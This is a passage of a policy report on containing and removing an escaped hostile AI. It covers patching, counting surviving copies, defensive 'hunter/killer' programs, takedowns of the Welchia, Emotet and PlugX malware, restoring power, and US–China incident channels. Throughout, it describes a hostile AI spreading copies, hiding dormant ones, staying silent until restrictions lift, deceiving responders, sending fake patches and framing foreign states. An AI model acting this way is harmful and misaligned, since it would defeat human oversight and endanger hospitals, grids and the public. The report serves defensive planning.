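| Flaws that the models reported | 26,153 | 1,885 |
| Fixes that the programme wrote and tested | No figure | 661 |
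| Fixes that maintainers made or accepted | 202 or 421, depending on the record | 458 |
| Fixes as a share of reported flaws | 1 to 2% | 24% |

Daybreak's share may be higher because it gives maintainers a tested fix to review. But OpenAI may also have discarded weak findings before counting, so the percentages don't show which programme works better. Both companies also reported their own results. Garrity, who works for a security company, found that the model had rated about 92% of a sample of flaws as serious, while maintainers agreed for only 51%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic would not release the details needed to check its claims.

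Companies can move much faster on code they own. Anthropic says that businesses using another of its tools patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, partly because they didn't have to wait for volunteers. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Neither Anthropic nor Mozilla reports how many machines have installed the fixes, the number that would matter most during a delay.

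### Would more time help?

The argument for using a delay to patch flaws is that software has a limited number of them. With a good model and a few extra weeks, defenders could fix the dangerous ones before the AI exploited them. If the fixes reached the important machines, the AI would have no way left to break in.

Different people often find the same software flaws, which is some evidence that the supply is limited. In 2026, researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six entries that targeted Firefox then withdrew, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), presumably because several depended on that flaw. But stronger models keep finding more. Mozilla found 271 flaws with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Programmers also add flaws as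 they write new code. Defenders can therefore remove the flaws their own model can find, but a more capable hostile AI may find others.

Fixing most of the flaws may not be enough. Suppose the AI knows 20 flaws that would each let it into a power company, and defenders have fixed a random 90% of all such flaws. The chance that all 20 are fixed is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If defenders have fixed 99%, the chance is about 82%. Against an AI trying to get into one particular target, the last few fixes help far more than the early ones.

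A swarm is easier to stop if it spreads through only one flaw. If each copy infects an average of three more machines before somebody deletes it, patching just over two thirds of the vulnerable machines brings the average below one, and the swarm shrinks. Patching helps less if the AI can switch to another flaw, as Guan and colleagues designed their laboratory worm to do.

Defenders may also not get to act first, because if the hostile AI is a developer's newest model, it may be better at finding flaws than anything they have. It can also learn from their fixes by comparing a program before and after a patch, then working out how to attack machines that don't have the patch yet. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026) reports that CISA worries AI will shorten the time between a fix and the first attack. WannaCry's creators took 59 days with the help of stolen code, and a capable AI would probably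 need less time.

Some flaws are outside the program being patched. Software can't change a chip's circuits, although it can sometimes avoid a faulty feature, which often makes the computer slower. In 2017 Belgian researchers published a flaw in the Wi-Fi standard itself, which affected even devices that followed the standard correctly, and every manufacturer had to produce its own fix. A delay of weeks would be too short to replace faulty equipment or redesign it so that physical limits prevent serious harm.

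An AI can also get in by deceiving people or using stolen passwords. Exploited flaws were the most common starting point for the data breaches in Verizon's report, but they accounted for only 31%, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. Attackers can also create flaws by winning people's trust. In 2024 someone using the name Jia Tan tried to plant a hidden way into XZ Utils, a tool used in many versions of Linux, according to Nextgov's *DARPA unveils winners of AI challenge to boost critical infrastructure cybersecurity* (2025). A maintainer who receives hundreds of AI-written fixes during an emergency might easily accept one from the hostile AI.

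### Patching before a crisis and during one

Before a crisis, organisations have time to test fixes and decide which machines come first. In June 2026, CISA issued rules for setting these priorities, which give US civilian agencies three days to deal with the most dangerous flaws. Earlier deadlines averaged two to three weeks. CISA considers whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them. At one agency that CISA studied, only 1% of flaws needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026).

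Agencies have until early December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines. Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's list of exploited flaws, doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet a three-day deadline. They can sometimes comply without a patch by disabling the vulnerable product or taking it off the internet, according to Satter (2026) in *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*.

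Once a hostile AI is spreading, it may enter a machine before the patch arrives. ABA Banking Journal's *With AI threats, CISA offers agencies guidelines for patching software vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes CISA's warning that "applying a patch generally does not evict a threat actor". If the AI has created its own administrator account, it can keep using that account after engineers close the flaw. Engineers therefore have to patch each machine and also search it for signs of entry, which takes much longer than patching alone.

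The order of releases also matters more in a crisis. Maintainers lose little by publishing a fix for a flaw that the AI is already using. If the AI may not know about a flaw, they should usually have the fix ready for rapid installation before they publish it, because publishing could give the AI a new way in. That might mean waiting a few hours for software that updates itself. If hospital equipment needs a technician's visit, disconnecting the machines before publishing could be safer.

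Responders would be tempted to skip testing, but if the fault rates from the AI Cyber Challenge applied in an emergency, even a good AI system would get roughly one patch in five or six wrong. A company could install each patch on 1% of its machines and wait a few hours before installing it on the rest, which would limit the damage from a bad patch without using much of the time available. It would also need to check the publisher's digital signature, because a hostile AI could send out fake patches.

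In three days, a well-prepared agency might deal with its most dangerous 1% of flaws, and automatic updates could reach many other machines. In a month, a determined organisation could probably patch most of its ordinary computers. A hospital with an old MRI scanner would still be waiting for the manufacturer's patch, so it would do better to disconnect the scanner from the network on the first day.

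## Deleting the system and restoring services

Containment gains time, but it may leave working copies of the AI. Gruetzemacher warns that if responders lift the restrictions before removing the threat, they will be roughly back where they were before containment, however long the restrictions lasted.

In a second outbreak, responders would have patches, a list of places to search and some idea of how the AI behaves, but surviving copies might have learned just as much about the responders. A government that had just put the public through one shutdown would also find it hard to order another, which probably matters more than what either side had learned.

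Removal is much easier if the AI doesn't resist, so Gruetzemacher treats accidents separately. In an accident, many AI agents might react to one another faster than people can supervise them, although none is trying to escape control. Engineers may then only need to disable the channel the agents use to coordinate. He suggests restarting the systems in a "safe mode", a restricted state for running checks, and keeping them there until engineers are satisfied. A hostile AI, however, may still be running inside the contained area and could try to deceive or persuade the people sent to remove it. Gruetzemacher would therefore keep each restriction in place until somebody has verified the removal.

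### Proving that no copy is left

A hostile AI could leave a dormant copy, or some means of restoring one, almost anywhere that responders haven't searched. They can't prove that none exists, but they can estimate how many they have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some twice and counting how many turn up both times. Suppose two teams search a network independently for copies of the AI. One team finds 80 and the other finds 60, and 48 copies are on both lists. The first team has found 48 of the second team's 60, or 80%, so its own 80 copies imply a total of about

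80 × 60 / 48 = 100

Together the teams have found 92 different copies, so they have probably missed about eight.

The method assumes that every copy is equally easy to find. If the AI had hidden ten more copies so well that neither team could detect them, neither list would change, and the teams would still think they had missed eight copies when they had missed 18. The estimate is therefore a good reason to keep the restrictions if it shows that copies are missing, but an estimate of zero is a poor reason to lift them.

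Waiting also provides some evidence about whether a copy has survived. Suppose responders think there is a 50% chance that one has, and that a surviving copy would have a 20% chance of revealing itself in any week. After four quiet weeks, the chance of a survivor falls to 29%, and after ten weeks to about 10%. But if any surviving copy would deliberately stay silent until the restrictions end, the quiet weeks provide no evidence and the chance is still 50%.

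Gruetzemacher describes leaving some of the restrictions in place indefinitely as a sure but extremely costly solution. For example, people could have electricity again while networks and household devices stayed disconnected. The AI would probably keep quiet, and people would be strongly tempted to reconnect everything. Replacing the computers and network equipment would give almost complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts that anyone would do it unless the damage had come close to threatening human survival. A small company could replace its machines in a week or two, but a whole country would need far longer than any delay in the examples so far.

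### Programs that fight the AI

People can't search millions of machines by hand, so responders might use defensive AI to find, block or delete the hostile AI. Vermeer examines two versions of this idea.

He credits the first, "digital vermin", to his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These self-copying programs would spread to the same machines as the hostile AI and slow it down by using up computing power on pointless calculations. Criminals already use hidden programs in much the same way to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Digital vermin wouldn't delete the AI, so they are another way of gaining time, although Gruetzemacher adds that the competition for resources might help to reveal where the AI is.

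Digital vermin would need advanced hacking skills to enter machines and stay there. Vermeer assumes that people could build this ability, since the hostile AI would presumably already have it. But the AI might have secured the machines it took over against other intruders. The vermin would have to modify themselves fast enough to settle in unfamiliar systems and survive the AI's attempts to remove them, and Vermeer is unsure they could. Ideally, they would also have an off switch for use after the crisis. Vermeer considers this optional because the AI might find and use the switch, and because stopping the AI might matter more than cleaning up afterwards.

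The vermin would also take computing power from the machines' owners. If they used nine tenths of a hospital server's capacity, the AI and the patient records system would both run at perhaps a tenth of their normal speed.

Vermeer's other proposal is "hunter/killer AI", which would spread through the same systems and delete the hostile AI wherever it found it. It would need the same hacking skills and have to be able to defeat an opponent that adapts and may have a lot of computing power. It would also have to stay under human control or reliably share human aims. Vermeer suspects that nobody could build a program both strong enough and controllable enough.

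If one person had to approve every deletion and took 30 seconds over each, approving the removal of 16,384 copies would take more than five and a half days without sleep, while the remaining copies doubled every 12 hours. Automatic approval would be much faster, but one mistake could delete legitimate software from thousands of machines. Another AI could supervise the hunter, but Vermeer thinks such limits might also make the hunter too weak to compete. If responders removed the limits, they would be releasing a second AI that could break into computers, copy itself and resist removal, and losing control of it too would make the problem considerably worse.

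Vermeer thinks the defenders' access to computing power might make up for the limits on their hunter program. The hostile AI might have to break into scattered machines to get computing power, while the hunter could legally use whole data centres. This assumes that more computing power makes a system more capable in practice. It probably does for some of the work, since the hunter could examine more logs and look for more software flaws at once. But it wouldn't help the hunter enter a machine with no flaw it knew about, or speed up human approval. The advantage would be greatest against a recently escaped system with few machines, and much smaller against an entrenched one that controlled money or data centres of its own.

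Simpler defensive AI already exists, such as the agents that Hugging Face used to reconstruct the July attack. They read records on the company's own systems without having to fight anything. Defensive systems can also have weaknesses. According to Axios, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's AI monitoring system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, only some of which Anthropic has patched.

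Gruetzemacher and Vermeer disagree about when to use such programs. Vermeer suggests releasing them first and then shutting down the internet to limit any further spread, with electromagnetic pulse as the last resort. Gruetzemacher would contain the AI first, because the programs can't immediately cut off its power or connections, and then use them to remove what was left. His order stops the AI from spreading while the programs work, but it also cuts the network they would travel through. Technicians could carry the programs into a single building on a storage drive but couldn't do this across several continents, so Vermeer's order may be the only practical one at that scale, even though the AI could keep spreading in the meantime.

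### Vermeer's conclusions

Vermeer told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people suggested "wild options" for stopping an AI without considering whether they would work. He concludes that existing technical tools may not work against an AI that has spread around the world. He finds defensive AI more promising than an electromagnetic pulse or an internet shutdown, but it is highly speculative and could create new dangers. Combining several methods would constrain the AI better than using one, though even that might fail.

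He therefore wants governments to plan with their partners in advance, and argues that prevention is imperative because there is probably no cure. Removing an AI from one company's servers would be a smaller task, much more like removing ordinary malware, which defenders have some experience doing.

### Welchia, Emotet and PlugX

The table compares three attempts to remove malicious software from computers that the people doing the removing didn't own.

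| | Welchia, 2003 | Emotet, 2021 | PlugX, 2024–25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they tried to remove | Blaster, a self-copying Windows program | Software that gave criminals access to infected computers | Spying software that spread on USB drives |
| Who did it | An unknown programmer | Police from several countries | French police, the security company Sekoia, the FBI and partners |
| Legal basis | None | Police powers over servers in their own countries | US court warrants; supervision by the Paris prosecutor |
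| How the removal worked | Another self-copying program broke in | Infected machines downloaded a police file as an update | A captured server sent a delete command |
| Scale | Disrupted 50,000 computers on one network | About 1.6 million infected computers | About 4,258 computers and networks in the US, and 5,539 internet addresses in an operation across ten countries |

Welchia is the closest precedent for a hunter/killer AI. It entered computers through the same Windows flaw as the Blaster worm, deleted Blaster if it was there and tried to install Microsoft's patch. Infected computers also sent test messages to find more machines to enter, and thousands of them doing this at once overwhelmed their networks.

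The US Navy's network had escaped Blaster because its antivirus software recognised the worm. Welchia then slowed web services on 50,000 Navy computers almost to a standstill, according to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003). The Navy had been testing Microsoft's patch carefully and was about to install it that week. Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003) calls the result the network's first serious shutdown, while a Navy captain told Route Fifty that the Navy had not shut it down. Both may be right, since a network can become unusable without anyone switching it off. *Re: msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (Weaver, 2003) passes on a report that three quarters of the network had been unusable, and calls this the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

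The Department of Veterans Affairs, which had coped well with Blaster, also struggled with Welchia. *Welchia Hits State Department Computers* (Naraine, 2003) reported that in September the program disabled, for a few hours, a State Department system for screening visa applicants. A later version, described in DShield's *port 135 spikes, Lovegate, Welchia.K, Mailbag, Unix Security*, could also enter through several other flaws. Defenders now had to remove Welchia too. A government would presumably test its own program better and limit its traffic. But it would have to do so during an emergency, and it might be unable to recall the program once it was copying itself.

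The police operation against Emotet was far more controlled. In January 2021 police took over the servers that sent instructions to infected computers and replaced the criminals' file with their own. Machines in other countries downloaded it as a normal update, and on 25 April it uninstalled Emotet. It did not remove other malicious software that Emotet had already installed. By November criminals had rebuilt Emotet with the help of computers infected with another program. Police had removed the software but not everyone who could rebuild it. A hostile AI could be both the software and the operator, so one surviving copy might be enough to start again.

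### The PlugX removal

The effort against PlugX had a better result but took much longer. The Justice Department says the Chinese government paid a hacking group called Mustang Panda to develop this version. The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries* reports that in 2020 the group added the ability to spread on USB drives. Sekoia took over one of the group's control servers in September 2023. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aime and Meslay, 2024) reports that 2.5 million internet addresses contacted the server over six months, 90,000 to 100,000 of them each day. A computer's address can change, so the number of infected computers was probably smaller than the six-month total.

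The software was unusually easy to remove. Its weak encryption let whoever controlled the server send it commands, including one to delete itself and its files, as Courthouse News explains. Sekoia could have sent that command to every infected machine, but it was worried about the law, so it gave its data to national authorities and let them decide.

Sekoia needed only a week to build a website where countries could choose which networks to clean. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for data on their infected networks, 22 were interested in active removal and ten went through with it. In the United States, the FBI first tested the commands to make sure they didn't affect legitimate functions or collect the contents of people's computers. It obtained the first of nine court warrants in August 2024, and the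 last expired on 3 January 2025. The FBI also arranged for internet providers to notify the computers' owners.

The process took about 16 months from the capture of the server and was still incomplete. The two removal counts add up to fewer than 10,000, about a tenth of the number of addresses that had been contacting the server each day, though this comparison is rough because addresses and computers aren't the same thing. SecurityWeek's *Self Spreading PlugX USB Drive Malware Plagues Over 90k IP Addresses* warned that the software could also survive on drives not plugged in during the clean-up and on computers without a network connection. A more thorough option could clean connected drives, but the operation mostly used the simpler command because it was less intrusive.

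Against a hostile AI, responders probably couldn't rely on such a command. PlugX kept contacting a captured server and following its commands for more than a year. An AI could change how its copies communicated as soon as it noticed the first deletions, and it would have no reason to accept instructions to delete itself. Testing would also be less reliable. The FBI could test its command on PlugX and expect the same result on other computers, because the program didn't change, but copies of an AI might differ from one another or behave differently during a test.

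A swarm of modest agents might be more vulnerable to this approach. The agents in the July incident shared a message board, and responders who controlled such a board might disrupt the group or identify its members. But they would need to act much faster than the PlugX team, whose sixteen months were about 17 times as long as the 28-day window in the invented example. Most of that time passed before the first US warrant.

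### Bringing services back

Gruetzemacher thinks recovery can begin once the AI is contained, but will be much easier if people have removed it completely. He warns that losing digital services for several days could severely disrupt supply chains, and that losing electricity would be worse.

Electricity has to return early because phones, water pumps, fuel stations and cold stores all need it. Engineers need to talk to one another to restart a grid, so the first power should go to control rooms and the communications between them. Public phone and payment networks can follow. Food distribution depends on all of these, because warehouses use computers to send out stock and lorries need fuel. Shops usually have enough food for a short wait. Medical care can't be left until last, because hospitals need fuel for their generators throughout, and people who use breathing machines at home may have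 only a few hours of battery power.

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows how long it took to restore electricity when nobody was attacking the grid. The power failed at 12:33, Spanish time. Engineers had the Portuguese transmission network working again shortly after midnight, about 12 hours later, and finished restoring Spain's at about four in the morning, after roughly 15 and a half hours. They used hydroelectric stations that could start without outside power, and electricity from France and Morocco. They restored small areas and gradually joined them, because connecting too many customers at once could have caused another failure.

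Even this fairly short blackout stopped trains, disrupted phone networks and contributed to several deaths. Spain's main business federation estimated the economic loss at about €1.6 billion.

Recovery from a hostile AI would probably take much longer than restoring power did in Spain. Spanish engineers could trust their control systems, and neighbouring countries still had electricity. In an AI emergency, somebody would have to check each important computer before reconnecting it. Suppose a hospital group has 5,000 computers and 50 technicians who each work ten hours a day. At half an hour per computer, they would need five days, if every check was reliable and they had clean software ready to install.

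Services would also have to be restored in an order that keeps the AI contained. Gruetzemacher gives the example of cutting off power to stop an AI, then disabling the networks before turning the power back on. Machines would restart without being able to reach one another, and engineers could then reconnect them in small groups. Grid operators would need a separate means of communication during this work.

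He wants a recovery to be judged both by its speed and by whether it preserves legitimate government and people's ability to change course later. A government that restored services in a week by giving one company permanent control over the country's computers would have failed on the second measure.

### How recovery costs limit containment

Leaders who expect a slow recovery will be less willing to order a shutdown. In the rule for doubtful alarms, p > C / (C + L), C is the harm done by responding to a false alarm, and it has to include harm during the recovery as well as during the shutdown itself.

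Suppose that ignoring a real alarm would cost €50 billion, and that a national power cut would cost €1.6 billion a day, roughly the estimated loss from the blackout in Spain. If the power were back after one day, leaders should order the cut once they were about 3% sure that the danger was real. If they had to keep the power off for two weeks while engineers searched for surviving copies, the cut would cost €22.4 billion and they would need to be about 31% sure. The real threshold would probably be higher, because a second week without power would do much more damage than the first day.

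A false alarm might also be especially hard to end. Engineers would find no copies if no AI had escaped, but they would also find none if one had hidden well. An official who had ordered the shutdown would have little to show the public and no clear way to tell when it was safe to end it.

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders are more likely to take drastic action if they know beforehand that the damage will be manageable, and preparation could help give them that confidence. Without it, they would probably favour measures they could reverse within hours, such as isolating one data centre. A minister might approve a one-day power cut on fairly weak evidence, but unprepared engineers couldn't promise to restore power safely the next day.

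## Coordinating between countries

A minister can order a data centre at home to stop, but the order has no force abroad. If the AI is running in both countries, the copies abroad can return to the machines at home as soon as those machines reconnect. Governments that want to use a delay together have to agree that the threat is real and isn't a disguised attack. They also have to agree on which facilities to stop, who acts on whose territory, and when to restart.

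Evidence of the threat may come from one company in one country, and a foreign government may have no way to inspect it. That government has reason to doubt even a true report of an escaped AI, because a state caught attacking a power grid could falsely blame one. A list of facilities that could run an escaped AI is also sensitive, because an enemy could use it to choose targets in a war.

Jurisdiction is complicated because the data centre, the chips and the customer may belong to three different countries. Chinese organisations have rented advanced processors in data centres abroad, which new American rules try to restrict, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If a hostile AI got into one of these customers' accounts, the host country could send police to the data centre, and the United States could press the cloud company to cut the service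 remotely. China might treat either step as an attack on a Chinese business.

Countries that agree to stop also need to agree about restarting. Idle data centres lose money every day, and the first country to switch its machines back on would gain an advantage over the others.

### Warning, joint shutdown and restraint

Governments could agree to warn one another without agreeing to shut anything down, and they could refrain from retaliating without agreeing to either. Each promise requires a different amount of trust and time.

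| Promise | What a government has to believe | Time available |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warn others of an incident | That they won't use the warning against it | Minutes to hours |
| Stop named machines while others do the same | That the others have really stopped | Days |
| Not retaliate for harm that an AI caused | That nobody ordered the attack | Minutes to hours, probably before investigators know the cause |

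A warning needs the least trust, because the government that receives it can check its own networks before taking any major action. The sender takes more of a risk, since it has to admit that it has lost control of something. It also has to send the warning quickly, before any damage is done, because a message sent after a hospital has lost power sounds like an excuse rather than evidence of good faith.

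Countries in a joint shutdown would need continuing proof that the others were complying. Satellites might show that a large site had stopped giving off heat, but not that a few servers inside it were still running. Restraint requires no equipment, but it would be the hardest measure for leaders, who would have to hold back while their own citizens were being harmed. They could promise to wait 24 hours before retaliating, even if they did not accept the other side's explanation. The promise would matter most while leaders feared further attacks, as participants did in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise.

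### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China took a first step towards a warning system for AI incidents in September 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put the idea to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and that the proposal left out export controls on chips. Five days later, Presidents Trump and Xi ended a summit in Washington, and their governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a separate dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

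| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, although China's text doesn't use the term. That disagreement is probably harmless. Neither text defines "incident", which is a more serious problem. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line.

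Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If July's break-in at Hugging Face had hit a Chinese company, it would have met Triolo's threshold on the first day but might never have met Chan's. Triolo also said that both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then need technical staff to handle the reports.

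玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, gives a fuller agenda for the November AI talks between China and the US. The two sides would define major risk and serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what happens to a side that fails to report. A source close to the Chinese negotiators said they had left these details for November because time was short in September.

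China's commerce ministry counts a meeting in September as the first US-China dialogue on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both sides had confirmed the next one for 27 November, but there is no firm public evidence that it took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in person in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Trump announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of what they would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

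The leaders also reached an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it appeared in no written statement, and neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance. The nuclear powers made even less progress on restraint. Trump, Xi and Russia's President Putin held the first meeting of all three countries' leaders, but they agreed only to keep talking about nuclear risks.

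As of 17 November, public statements still didn't say who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). The channel is also part of the two countries' trade talks, so if those collapsed, the officials responsible for AI warnings might stop meeting too. A US rule further restricting China's access to AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). China's commerce ministry had already threatened countermeasures, and the trade truce faces a deadline in January (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*).

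A line between two governments also leaves out every other government. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had broken into one of its government health portals, so it has reason to want warnings too. In November it agreed with China to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and applications, according to UDN's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Connecting every pair of 20 countries would take 190 separate lines, and a warning could reach some governments days after others.

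### How long earlier channels took

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments set up a direct line the next year. Later agreements covered accidents and routine notifications, and their dates give a rough idea of how long such arrangements take.

| Arrangement | Starting point | Signed | Working or in force | Total time |
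| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington–Moscow hotline | Missile crisis, October 1962 | June 1963 | August 1963 | About 10 months |
| Convention on early notification of nuclear accidents | Chernobyl, April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
| US–Soviet Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Leaders agree to study the idea, November 1985 | September 1987 | April 1988 | About 29 months |
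| US–China defence telephone link | Agreement in principle, November 2007 | February 2008 | April 2008 | About 5 months |

The fastest channel took five months to set up, so governments that start from nothing during a 28-day window would almost certainly be too late. Equipment was rarely the main obstacle. Engineers had the 1963 hotline working about ten weeks after the agreement was signed, and most of the time before that went on diplomacy. By these standards, the US–China AI channel isn't unusually slow two months after its announcement.

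Some of the wording in the nuclear agreements is also useful. A 1971 US–Soviet agreement requires each side to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could involve a nuclear detonation and lead to war. The word "unexplained" means nobody has to finish an investigation before sending a warning. A similar rule for an AI channel would have required a message in July as soon as OpenAI saw forbidden access to foreign machines, even if it had no idea why the agents were there.

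The original hotline carried written text, and the two sides delivered the encryption keys through their embassies. An AI channel would need similar safeguards, because a hostile AI that could imitate a president or a duty officer might use the line to start a war.

A working hotline is still useless if nobody answers. After the US Air Force shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before the first emergency. Regular test messages about minor incidents would be an easy way to build that habit, and would show each side what a routine report looks like, so that an urgent one would stand out.

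### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, suggests that governments draft agreements now and keep them ready for a crisis. Its researchers found that governments in a crisis seldom create new ways of governing and more often start using ones that already exist. They call the drafts "off-the-shelf" or "dormant" and set three conditions for making them work. States should settle the core obligations, wording and arrangements for compliance in the first draft. The draft should come in separate parts, so that governments can choose those that fit the crisis. It should also rely on existing enforcement bodies, even if it creates new ones.

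An agreement between countries on responding to a hostile AI could have several parts. One might require a warning within an hour, and another a 24-hour pause before retaliation. A third might list the facilities each country would shut down, and a fourth the tests those facilities must pass before restarting. A government that wouldn't accept the third part could still use the first two.

Chatham House offers as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, an international agreement to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, refrigerant gases that warm the climate. The United States had led work on a full draft years earlier, and countries could adopt an agreement fairly quickly once their politics aligned. This supports the idea that drafts remain usable until they are needed, but it doesn't show that they work in an emergency, because nobody needed the amendment within days and it came into force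 more than two years after its adoption.

There is still a good argument for drafting an agreement in advance. The earlier channels took from five months to more than two years, so without a draft, governments probably couldn't reach a detailed agreement in a short time. Drafting is also cheap and requires no commitment. Chinese and American lawyers could agree on what "stop a facility" means without either government promising to stop one. Leaders who find such a promise unacceptable in a quiet year might accept it on the second day of a worldwide attack, when the alternative looks worse, and they would then have only a few blanks to fill in.

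But a signed text doesn't by itself enable anyone to switch anything off. Someone has to know which building to enter, hold the keys and speak a language the operator understands, and people usually discover what is missing when they practise. England's health department had a plan for cyberattacks before WannaCry but hadn't tested it locally. The National Audit Office found that, as a result, it wasn't immediately clear who should lead the response. Chatham House accepts much of this objection, saying that the use of any draft depends on political will at the time and that the means of technical intervention don't yet exist at scale. It therefore also wants crisis exercises, kill switches built into AI systems, and teams of experts who can work across borders.

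The objection is much stronger against a promise of joint shutdown than against promises of warning or restraint. A warning needs little more than a text, a tested line and two duty officers, and restraint needs only leaders who know the text and are willing to follow it. A joint shutdown needs lists of machines, people with authority to stop them and a way to check that they have stopped. A draft could help most with warnings and restraint, even if nobody ever built the equipment for a joint shutdown.

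Countries could rehearse shutdowns on a very small scale. Each might stop one agreed rack of servers while foreign observers watched, then restart it. That would reveal practical problems, such as a three-week wait for an inspector's visa, at almost no cost. Chatham House suggests starting the expert teams among countries that already share intelligence, and mentions the EU, the G7, ASEAN and the Five Eyes alliance as possible bases. That would be easier than starting with rivals, but none of these groups includes China, and a worldwide response could hardly leave out China's data centres.

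### The threat of sabotage

Governments that don't trust each other might still restrain each other through fear. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that a state racing to build an AI far stronger than its rivals' could dominate them if it keeps control of the AI, and would endanger them if it loses control. The rivals therefore have reason to disable the project, and a state that expects this should be less willing to race.

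The methods escalate in steps. States begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model's weights or making its chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then physical attacks, and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To prevent misunderstandings, they want states to make these steps clear to one another, build large data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They expect the resulting standoff to delay superintelligence and prevent many losses of control, but not to last for decades.

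MAIM is meant to influence governments before they build a dangerous system. Once a hostile AI has escaped and no state controls it, it is too late to deter anyone from building it. The threats would still affect how governments deal with one another.

Some of the preparations for sabotage could also help countries carry out a joint shutdown. Inspectors who had visited a rival's data centres would already know where the machines were and whom to call. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention "joint off-switches", which would provide the equipment that a joint shutdown lacks. A state that had worked out how to disable a data centre's cooling might even share the method with the government that owned the data centre.

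But a threat of sabotage also gives a state a reason to hide an accident. Suppose a government thinks it has a 90% chance of containing an escaped AI quietly, and that failure would cost it $100 billion. Hiding the accident has an expected cost of $10 billion. If reporting it would bring enough foreign help to make failure very unlikely, and would cost only $5 billion in lost business, the government should report it. If the government also expects a rival to respond by wrecking a $20 billion data centre, reporting costs $25 billion and hiding the accident looks cheaper. Other countries then get no warning, and the government hasn't counted their losses in its calculation.

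Sabotage would also make the facts harder to establish. Training runs are unpredictable, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that this can disguise many cyberattacks. A government whose AI began to misbehave would have to consider whether a rival had caused it, and a denial over the hotline would be hard to believe from a state that had openly prepared for secret sabotage. A hostile AI could exploit this by leaving false signs of a foreign attack. It might also find the hidden access that intelligence agencies had planted in each other's data centres and use it to spread.

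During an emergency, threats of sabotage would probably hinder cooperation more than they helped. States could reduce the harm by promising not to attack a facility if its owner had promptly reported an accident and begun to shut the facility down. That promise would be easy to include in a draft agreement, but a government would need to see its rival keep smaller promises before relying on this one.

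### One hostile AI in three countries

Suppose a hostile AI from Country X is running in data centres in X, Y and Z. X and Y accept the evidence, but Z suspects that X is trying to cripple its AI industry. As in the slower version of the earlier invented example, the AI spreads by doubling every 48 hours, and the window is 28 days. X warns the others on day 3, once it understands the problem, and X and Y can finish their response on day 9. Z wants 14 days to check the evidence first and can't finish until day 23.

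If X and Y wait to act with Z, the AI will have about 2,900 copies by day 23, five days before the window closes. If X had spent a week clearing the warning with its lawyers, Z would have finished checking it on day 30, after the window had closed. An early warning is therefore valuable even though Z doesn't believe it, because Z can start its two weeks of checking sooner.

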